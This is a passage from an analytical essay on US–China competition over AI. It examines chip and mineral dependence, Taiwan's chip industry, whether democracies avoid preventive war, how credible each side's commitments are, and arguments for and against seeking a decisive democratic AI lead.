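The exchange of 2025 supports the idea that mutual dependence restrains both countries. Each government showed that it could hurt the other, and both drew back within weeks. But they were choosing between trade measures, not deciding whether to go to war. China's suspensions of its ban on critical mineral exports are also becoming shorter. The first lasted a year, and the latest lasts two months, roughly until the wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), notes that China still requires ordinary licences and still prohibits sales to the American military.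 The day after China announced the extension for gallium, the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

Magnets resemble Japan's oil more closely than chips do, because factories use them up in making motors or missiles and have to replace them. Infocom (2026) reports that American negotiators were still raising shortages of rare earths at the September summit. The United States is far better placed than Japan was, because it has its own mine in California and friendly suppliers such as Australia. But it still needs time to build refineries, and Tom's Hardware expected none of the new Western projects to reach large scale within a year of the 2025 truce.

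### Pax Silica, China's partners and energy

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who organised it, said in January that the 20th century ran on oil and that "the 21st century will run on compute and the minerals that feed it", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). By June the coalition had about twenty members, including the European Union, India, Japan and the Netherlands. It rested so far on declarations of principle, according to an article that month in ABC Color, *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

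Ten members went a little further in San Francisco on 15 November, agreeing to protect sensitive technologies together and set up working groups. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they commit to reducing "excessive dependencies". It does not mention China, whose foreign ministry responded by criticising "exclusive groupings". The Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, did not sign. Neither did Taiwan, which was not on the list of members published in June.

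Membership does not guarantee access to chips. The rule Washington announced a day later requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had just signed, though it exempts some American-linked and pre-approved buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that Israeli chip designers, whose government also signed, cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless Washington has already approved them. An ally that can lose its supply this way has its own reason to look for another supplier.

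China's equivalents are looser. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, open to all countries and with headquarters in Shanghai. China's hold on supplies depends more on companies than on treaties. Chinese firms own about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel-refining capacity and many of the cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Indonesia now needs American permission to import advanced chips, so both powers can put pressure on it.

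China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States but relies on imported oil. In the RAND working paper *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025), Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda calculate that China has added about 50 gigawatts a year since 2010 and the United States about 1. China built a 1,287-mile power line from Sichuan to the east coast in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took more than 15 years from proposal to groundbreaking. But China imports roughly 70 per cent of its oil, much of it from the Persian Gulf. During the Iran war, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

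China most resembles Japan in 1941 in its dependence on imported oil, since the American navy could stop most of its seaborne imports in a war. But China is better protected than Japan was, because it generates most of its electricity from its own coal, water, wind and sunlight, can buy oil overland from Russia, and in 2025 held oil stocks equal to roughly a hundred days of imports.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the H200s that Washington approved for export to China. Many Taiwanese regard the factories as a "silicon shield". An invasion would cut off chips that China's economy needs, and might force the United States to fight because it needs them too. *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (2022), a study of the industry's environmental effects, calls the shield a well-described strategy against the mainland's ambitions.

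The shield deters Beijing because an attack would harm China, and American export controls have reduced that harm. China still buys large quantities of less advanced chips from Taiwan, but it can no longer freely buy the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, and could even give China a decisive advantage.

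The existing stock of chips makes a quick reversal of the American lead unlikely. Suppose that an invasion cut the United States off from all new AI chips when it had about 12 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million. If Chinese factories made 0.6 million in the first year and doubled their output annually, China would take the lead in the fifth year. If their output stayed the same, China would need about 17 years. American chips would wear out in the meantime, but factories in Arizona and South Korea could replace some of them. Destroying Taiwan's plants would therefore do little for a leader who wanted to overtake the United States quickly, but more for one who wanted to stop the gap from widening.

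China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip plants, which need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then the chairman of TSMC, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the island's chip industry. In the 1950s, decades before TSMC opened in 1987, China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government.

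Both countries are trying to rely less on Taiwan for chips. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, where it promised in 2025 to raise its investment to $165 billion, and China is funding its own chip factories. How this affects the risk of an attack depends on which country succeeds first.

| Who still relies on Taiwan's chips | Effect on Beijing's choice | Effect on Washington's choice |
|---|---|---|
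| Both countries | An attack would hurt China as well | Strong economic reason to defend the island |
| Only the United States | An attack would mainly hurt its rival | Strong economic reason to defend the island |
| Only China | An attack would mainly hurt China | Weaker economic reason to defend the island |
| Neither country | Chips no longer affect the decision | Only political and military reasons remain |

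The situation today is between the first and second rows. An American president has the most reason to fight when the United States relies on the island alone. This may offset China's greater temptation, but not if China's leader doubts that the United States would fight.

Some American strategists wanted to use China's reliance on foreign chips as a deterrent. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, discusses whether the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking tools further to prolong that reliance, and treats this as a difficult choice with significant costs. An interviewer of the historian Chris Miller, on Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media* page, had expected Washington to hold its 2022 controls in reserve as a threat against a move on Taiwan. Each control that Washington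 imposes in peacetime weakens such a threat, because it leaves less to withhold if China invades.

The pace of AI progress also affects whether dependence restrains or provokes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if very powerful AI arrives soon, but that if it takes longer, China will probably develop its own chip industry and become independent of Taiwan. Slow progress would therefore let the restraint from dependence fade before AI had changed the balance of power, while fast progress would leave China short of chips when its leaders most feared American dominance.

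### Building the blocs and living in them

In Copeland's example, a state earns 110 from trade, would earn 85 after a sudden cut-off, and could get 95 by force. As it builds substitutes, its income after a cut-off would rise from 85 towards 100, passing 95 when the work is two-thirds done. The danger seems greatest if its supplier cuts it off before then, because war would look better than waiting. If the supplier keeps selling until the substitutes are ready, the state never has that incentive for war.

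The supplier has the opposite incentive, to act early, because its power to hurt the buyer falls from 25 to 10 as substitutes appear. But using a chokepoint early also frightens the buyer most. Washington tightened its chip controls while China could produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, and Beijing restricted rare earths while the United States had almost no refineries for them. Neither government has used its full power, which may be why neither dispute has escalated further.

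Two blocs that had finished separating their economies would probably be safer than this period, because a self-sufficient state keeps its 100 whatever its rival does. Trade that both sides expect to last would be safer still, because in the example it makes peace worth 15 more than war, compared with 5 more for the self-sufficient state. If a new AI system raised the expected value of an attack from 95 to 102, the self-sufficient state would attack, but a state that expected trade to last, and so valued peace at 110, would not.

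The two countries are also unlikely to end their dependence at the same time. Opening mines and refineries takes years, but the techniques are old, whereas China has spent a decade trying to match the machines that print advanced chips. If the United States stopped needing Chinese magnets first, it could tighten its chip controls without fear of China restricting magnet exports as it did in 2025. China would then be the more dependent side and would have lost its best means, short of force, of protecting its supplies. Chinese leaders could anticipate this and tighten mineral controls first. Even if China made all its own chips, it would still import oil by sea.

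## Whether different political systems make the rivalry more dangerous

The calculations so far have treated the United States and China as governments of the same kind. But American leaders face elections, courts and a critical press, while the Communist Party has ruled China without competition since 1949. This difference could affect whether each government would attack, whether its rival would believe its promises, and how much it thinks it would lose by falling behind.

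### Whether democracies avoid preventive war

In 1992 the American political scientist Randall Schweller claimed that every great power to start a preventive war had been non-democratic, from Sparta in its war on Athens to Germany in its invasion of the Soviet Union. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, sets out Schweller's two reasons. Voters are reluctant to accept the taxes and deaths of a war over a danger that may never arrive. They also tend to think an unprovoked attack is wrong, and public opinion limits what elected leaders can do.

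The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems that democracies avoid preventive war, because few great powers before 1945 were democracies. If democracies accounted for a tenth of great-power history and were no more peaceful than other states, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of ten preventive wars was started by a democracy.

The best evidence for Schweller's argument comes from the early Cold War. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", according to *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005). Silverstone doubts that the years before 1949 tested this principle, since the United States had only 13 atomic bombs in July 1947. During the Berlin blockade, two senior defence officials urged Truman to consider a plan that needed about 100 bombs, but the country had 50 bombs and only 32 aircraft to deliver them. Yet Truman never ordered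 a crash programme to build the force such a war required, which suggests that he was not simply waiting until he had the weapons.

American opinion was more flexible in 2002, when 77 per cent of senators and 69 per cent of the House of Representatives voted to authorise war against Iraq. Silverstone found that most Americans disliked preventive war in the abstract, and that those who supported this one did so mainly because they feared Iraq might help terrorists use weapons of mass destruction. A president who linked Chinese AI to a coming attack on American power grids might win similar support on similarly uncertain evidence.

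The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. Jordan Tama, a specialist on Congress, said in American University's *What Role Does Congress Play in the U.S.’s War with Iran?* (2026) that about three-fifths of Americans opposed the war. Christopher Preble, in *Experts React* (Grieco, Preble and colleagues, 2026), called it "a premeditated, preventive war". By 16 April the Senate had rejected a war powers resolution for the fourth time, according to Carleton University. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, thought that the attack strained even presidents' own generous view of their legal powers.

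Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the United States, so those cases do not refute the narrower claim that democracies avoid preventive wars against their equals. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is harder to reconcile with that claim, because Israeli leaders feared what Egypt would do with the weapons it had just bought from Czechoslovakia. In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, Levy (2008) rejected as too strong the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars. In a later commentary, *Preventive War*, he treats it as plausible, though untested, that democracies are more constrained than other states.

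One of Levy's reasons is that elected leaders face the political consequences of a war they start, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Suppose that attacking would do a leader 6 units of harm, and that holding back would do 4 units a year once the rival pulled ahead. If the rival will pull ahead in four years, a president with two years left counts none of the harm from waiting and does not attack. A ruler who expects ten more years in power counts six years of it, or 24 units, and attacks. But if the rival is about to pull ahead, the president counts 8 units and attacks too. Elections therefore protect against preventive war only when the danger is distant, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years do not think it is.

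Voters can also restrain only actions that they know about and that burden them. Sabotaging a data centre with software requires no conscription, new taxes or public debate. Democracy is therefore least likely to prevent covert sabotage, which already seemed the hardest kind of attack to rule out.

There is no evidence that Beijing is eager for preventive war, although it can plan in secret and does not have to worry about losing an election. Its 1969 attack on a Soviet patrol on their disputed border was meant to deter a stronger neighbour.

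### Whose promises a rival could believe

In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that democratic leaders can make more convincing threats than autocrats. If a president publicly threatens force and then backs down, voters may punish the retreat. The rival knows this, so it takes the threat seriously. Political scientists call the political damage from backing down an audience cost.

Later work found that autocrats can also be punished at home for backing down from a threat. Jessica Weeks concluded in 2008 that in most one-party states other senior figures can punish a leader who bluffs, which makes these states' threats about as believable as those of democracies. This may be less true of China since Xi Jinping concentrated power in his own hands and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. Jessica Chen Weiss showed that Beijing also uses public protests to signal its intentions. It allowed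 angry protests after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 to calm the dispute over a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter.

Audience costs do more to make a government's threats credible than its promises of restraint, because few voters would punish a president who broke a promise to China and gained by it. Domestic politics could therefore make an arrangement that relies on threats, such as MAIM, somewhat more credible, but would add very little credibility to a pledge not to use a decisive lead.

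American promises also change with the president. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and began leaving again on Trump's first day back in office. A treaty is harder to undo, since it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences without a vote in Congress. The United States also tightened and loosened its rules on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies within a year. A Chinese negotiator would be sensible to assume that any American concession might end when the next president takes office in January 2029.

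Chinese policy has more continuity at the top than American policy, but outsiders have fewer ways to check whether Beijing is keeping its word. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, disputed reefs in the South China Sea. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put missiles on three of them. Beijing called its weapons defensive and accused American naval patrols of militarising the area. Satellites can photograph a reef, which is how the missiles came to light. If China made a similar promise about what its AI laboratories train, foreign governments could not rely on an opposition party, an independent court or a free press to expose a breach.

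American openness helps a suspicious rival learn what the United States is doing, but slowly. The National Security Agency began collecting data from American internet companies under its PRISM programme in 2007, and a contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed it to the world in 2013. If a lead in AI could become decisive within a year or two, a leak after six years would come too late.

Private firms also complicate American promises of restraint, because they own the most advanced American models and a president would have to make them comply. Segal describes how the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, then designated the company a supply-chain risk even as American forces used its Claude model in operations in Iran. Officials in Beijing could take some comfort from the company's resistance, but they could also conclude that the American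 government punishes companies that resist.

China's leading AI companies are mostly private too, but Segal considers the Communist Party "in command" of them and counts the stability of this relationship as a competitive advantage. Beijing can move fast. In November 2020 its regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to begin. If Chinese leaders agreed to limit AI training, they could probably impose the limit on their companies faster than an American president could. They could also order one company to ignore the limit, and that order would be much less likely to leak than an American one.

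Washington would therefore mainly fear secret cheating, and technical inspection could reduce that fear. Beijing would mainly fear that a later US president would openly abandon the deal. Inspection cannot prevent that, so advance notice of withdrawal, or limits that take a year or more to undo, would do more to reassure Beijing.

### When defeat would end the regime

In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened by a state the further its ideology is from their own. They fear its example will encourage opponents at home, and they expect to come into conflict with it eventually. The end of the Cold War fits his theory. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in Moscow in 1988, with Gorbachev's reforms under way, he said he had been talking about another era, even though the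 Soviet Union still had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads. But Gorbachev was also making concessions on weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the change of ideology contributed.

Ideology explains other alignments less well. The Soviet Union and China, both communist, came close to war in 1969, and less than three years later Richard Nixon went to Beijing to seek better relations with Mao Zedong. Haas can attribute the near-war to a widening doctrinal dispute between Moscow and Beijing, but Nixon's visit seems to owe more to American and Chinese fear of the Soviet Union.

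Ideological hostility also does not have to lead to an attack. A government that expects its rival's system to decay has a reason to wait. In NSC-68, Truman's officials wrote that no other value system was "so wholly irreconcilable with ours" as the Soviet one, and they expected Moscow to have enough atomic bombs by 1954 to threaten a decisive surprise attack. They still rejected preventive war, partly because they hoped the Soviet system would change in time.

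Chinese leaders would find that hope threatening, because the change Americans wanted in Moscow ended the rule of the Soviet Communist Party. In 2013 the Chinese party circulated an internal warning, known as Document Number Nine, against constitutional democracy, an independent press and other ideas it regarded as Western. The party's leaders could lose power, and perhaps their freedom, in a defeat that most Chinese people would survive.

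In the earlier calculation, the acceptable risk of nuclear war rose from about 3 to about 15 per cent for a leader who thought domination as bad as the war. China's Party leaders might consider the fall of their regime as bad as nuclear war. American leaders also fear domination by an authoritarian power, but a president who loses a contest with China, and then an election, can return to private life.

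Kelly Grieco, writing alongside Preble, cites a study of thirty conflicts between the United States and weaker states from 1918 to 2003, which found that American coercion failed most often when it threatened the weaker state's survival. Trump had just told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing stopped, and Grieco thought this left Iran's rulers no reason to hold back. Chinese leaders who watched the war might be more inclined to see an American lead in AI as a threat to themselves.

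Washington could try to separate the competition from the question of who rules China. RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) urged it to accept the Communist Party's legitimacy, but RAND has withdrawn the report for further review, so the advice cannot count as RAND's settled view. The next president could also retract any statement accepting the Party's legitimacy.

In "The Age of Uneasy Peace" (Foreign Affairs, 2019), the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong expected countries to form shifting alliances on particular issues instead of two rigid ideological blocs. He also expected nuclear weapons to keep the competition short of war. Membership of the supply-chain coalitions partly supports his prediction about alliances, since the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, has joined the American one.

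### The case for a democratic lead

Some Americans believe that the danger comes from letting an authoritarian state catch up, and that the safest outcome is a large lead for the United States and its allies.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military and economic advantage. He thought a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe, while a close rival would force them to rush. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain robust military superiority through AI, then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported its aims.

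CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by Bill Drexel, is about rules more than war. It covers military uses of AI, state surveillance, human genetic engineering and catastrophic accidents, and rates the prospects for cooperation with China from "negligible" on surveillance to "medium-low" on catastrophic risks. Drexel considers China's safety culture deficient. He expects that if the two countries were nearly equal in technology, each would loosen its standards to keep up with the other, so he wants the United States to seek decisive technical superiority.

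This contradicts Mearsheimer's view that near-equality keeps the peace, although the two writers fear different things. An American lead may produce better rules on surveillance, as Drexel argues, and also make war more likely, as Mearsheimer argues. Drexel's pessimism about diplomacy is also slightly dated. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which falls within the area where he thought cooperation least unlikely.

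Aschenbrenner's point about safety is stronger, since a close contest encourages haste in this field's models of racing. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. With a lead of about six and a half months, the United States would use up nearly half of it by pausing for three months to test, and a government that had raced to stay ahead of China would be under pressure not to pause at all.

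The main objection is that pursuing the lead creates the danger that it is supposed to prevent. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the argument for racing into four claims:

- AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment.
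- Racing for it remains the best choice after rivals have reacted.

Advocates usually argue for the last claim and assume the others. Mateusz doubts the third claim. A country can be much more powerful than its enemy and still fail to impose its will, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Iran is a newer example. In *The Iran War*, Schmitt (2026) judged in November that the United States was losing despite winning nearly every military engagement.

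If the third claim is false, the United States could end up strong enough to terrify China but not to control it. By then, Beijing might have started its own crash programme, or attacked because it believed American officials' claims that their lead would be decisive. Mateusz warns that the race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Advocates can answer that a democracy has held a decisive weapon before without trying to rule the world. During the American atomic monopoly, Truman tried to put nuclear weapons under international control. But the early American arsenal was too small for Washington to dictate terms to Moscow. The Soviet government was also not reassured, and it built its own bomb as fast as it could.

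The risk of attack also depends less on whether a democratic lead would be benign than on whether Beijing expects it to be. Amodei hoped that a lasting democratic advantage might bring an "eternal 1991", meaning a permanent version of the moment when democracy seemed to have won. The Soviet Communist Party lost power that year, and Xi has repeatedly cited its collapse to Chinese officials as a warning.

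### A Chinese account of the race

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the idea of a race is itself a cause of danger. In Xiao's view, talk of a race ignores how far AI still depends on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source software. It also rewards speed, so governments and companies share less about risks, and it leads officials to read even precautions as hostile moves.

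Xiao shares LaRoche's worry that an accident involving AI could look like an attack, and adds that officials would have little time to tell the difference because AI systems act quickly. Even without a decisive lead or a belief in superintelligence, this could lead to pre-emption in the strict sense, since a government that mistakes an accident for the start of an attack may try to strike before the attack continues.

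Xiao does not blame either country for the race and accepts that competition will continue, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans largely invented the race. Chinese scholars publish within limits set by the Party, and the Tsinghua centre's founder, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Xiao's essay is therefore better evidence of what well-connected Chinese experts want Americans to hear than of what the leadership plans. China's government has also talked about leading in AI, and in 2017 it set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

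Xiao suggests small steps rather than a grand agreement. Like the Soviet–American hotline, these steps would not require much trust. They include technical exchanges on how to test AI for safety, a shared vocabulary for risks, a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear, and exercises in which both sides rehearse a system failure. The incident channel agreed in September resembles the proposed way to communicate about incidents. Joint exercises may be harder to arrange while American analysts such as Stokes are urging their government to rehearse blocking a Chinese AGI programme.
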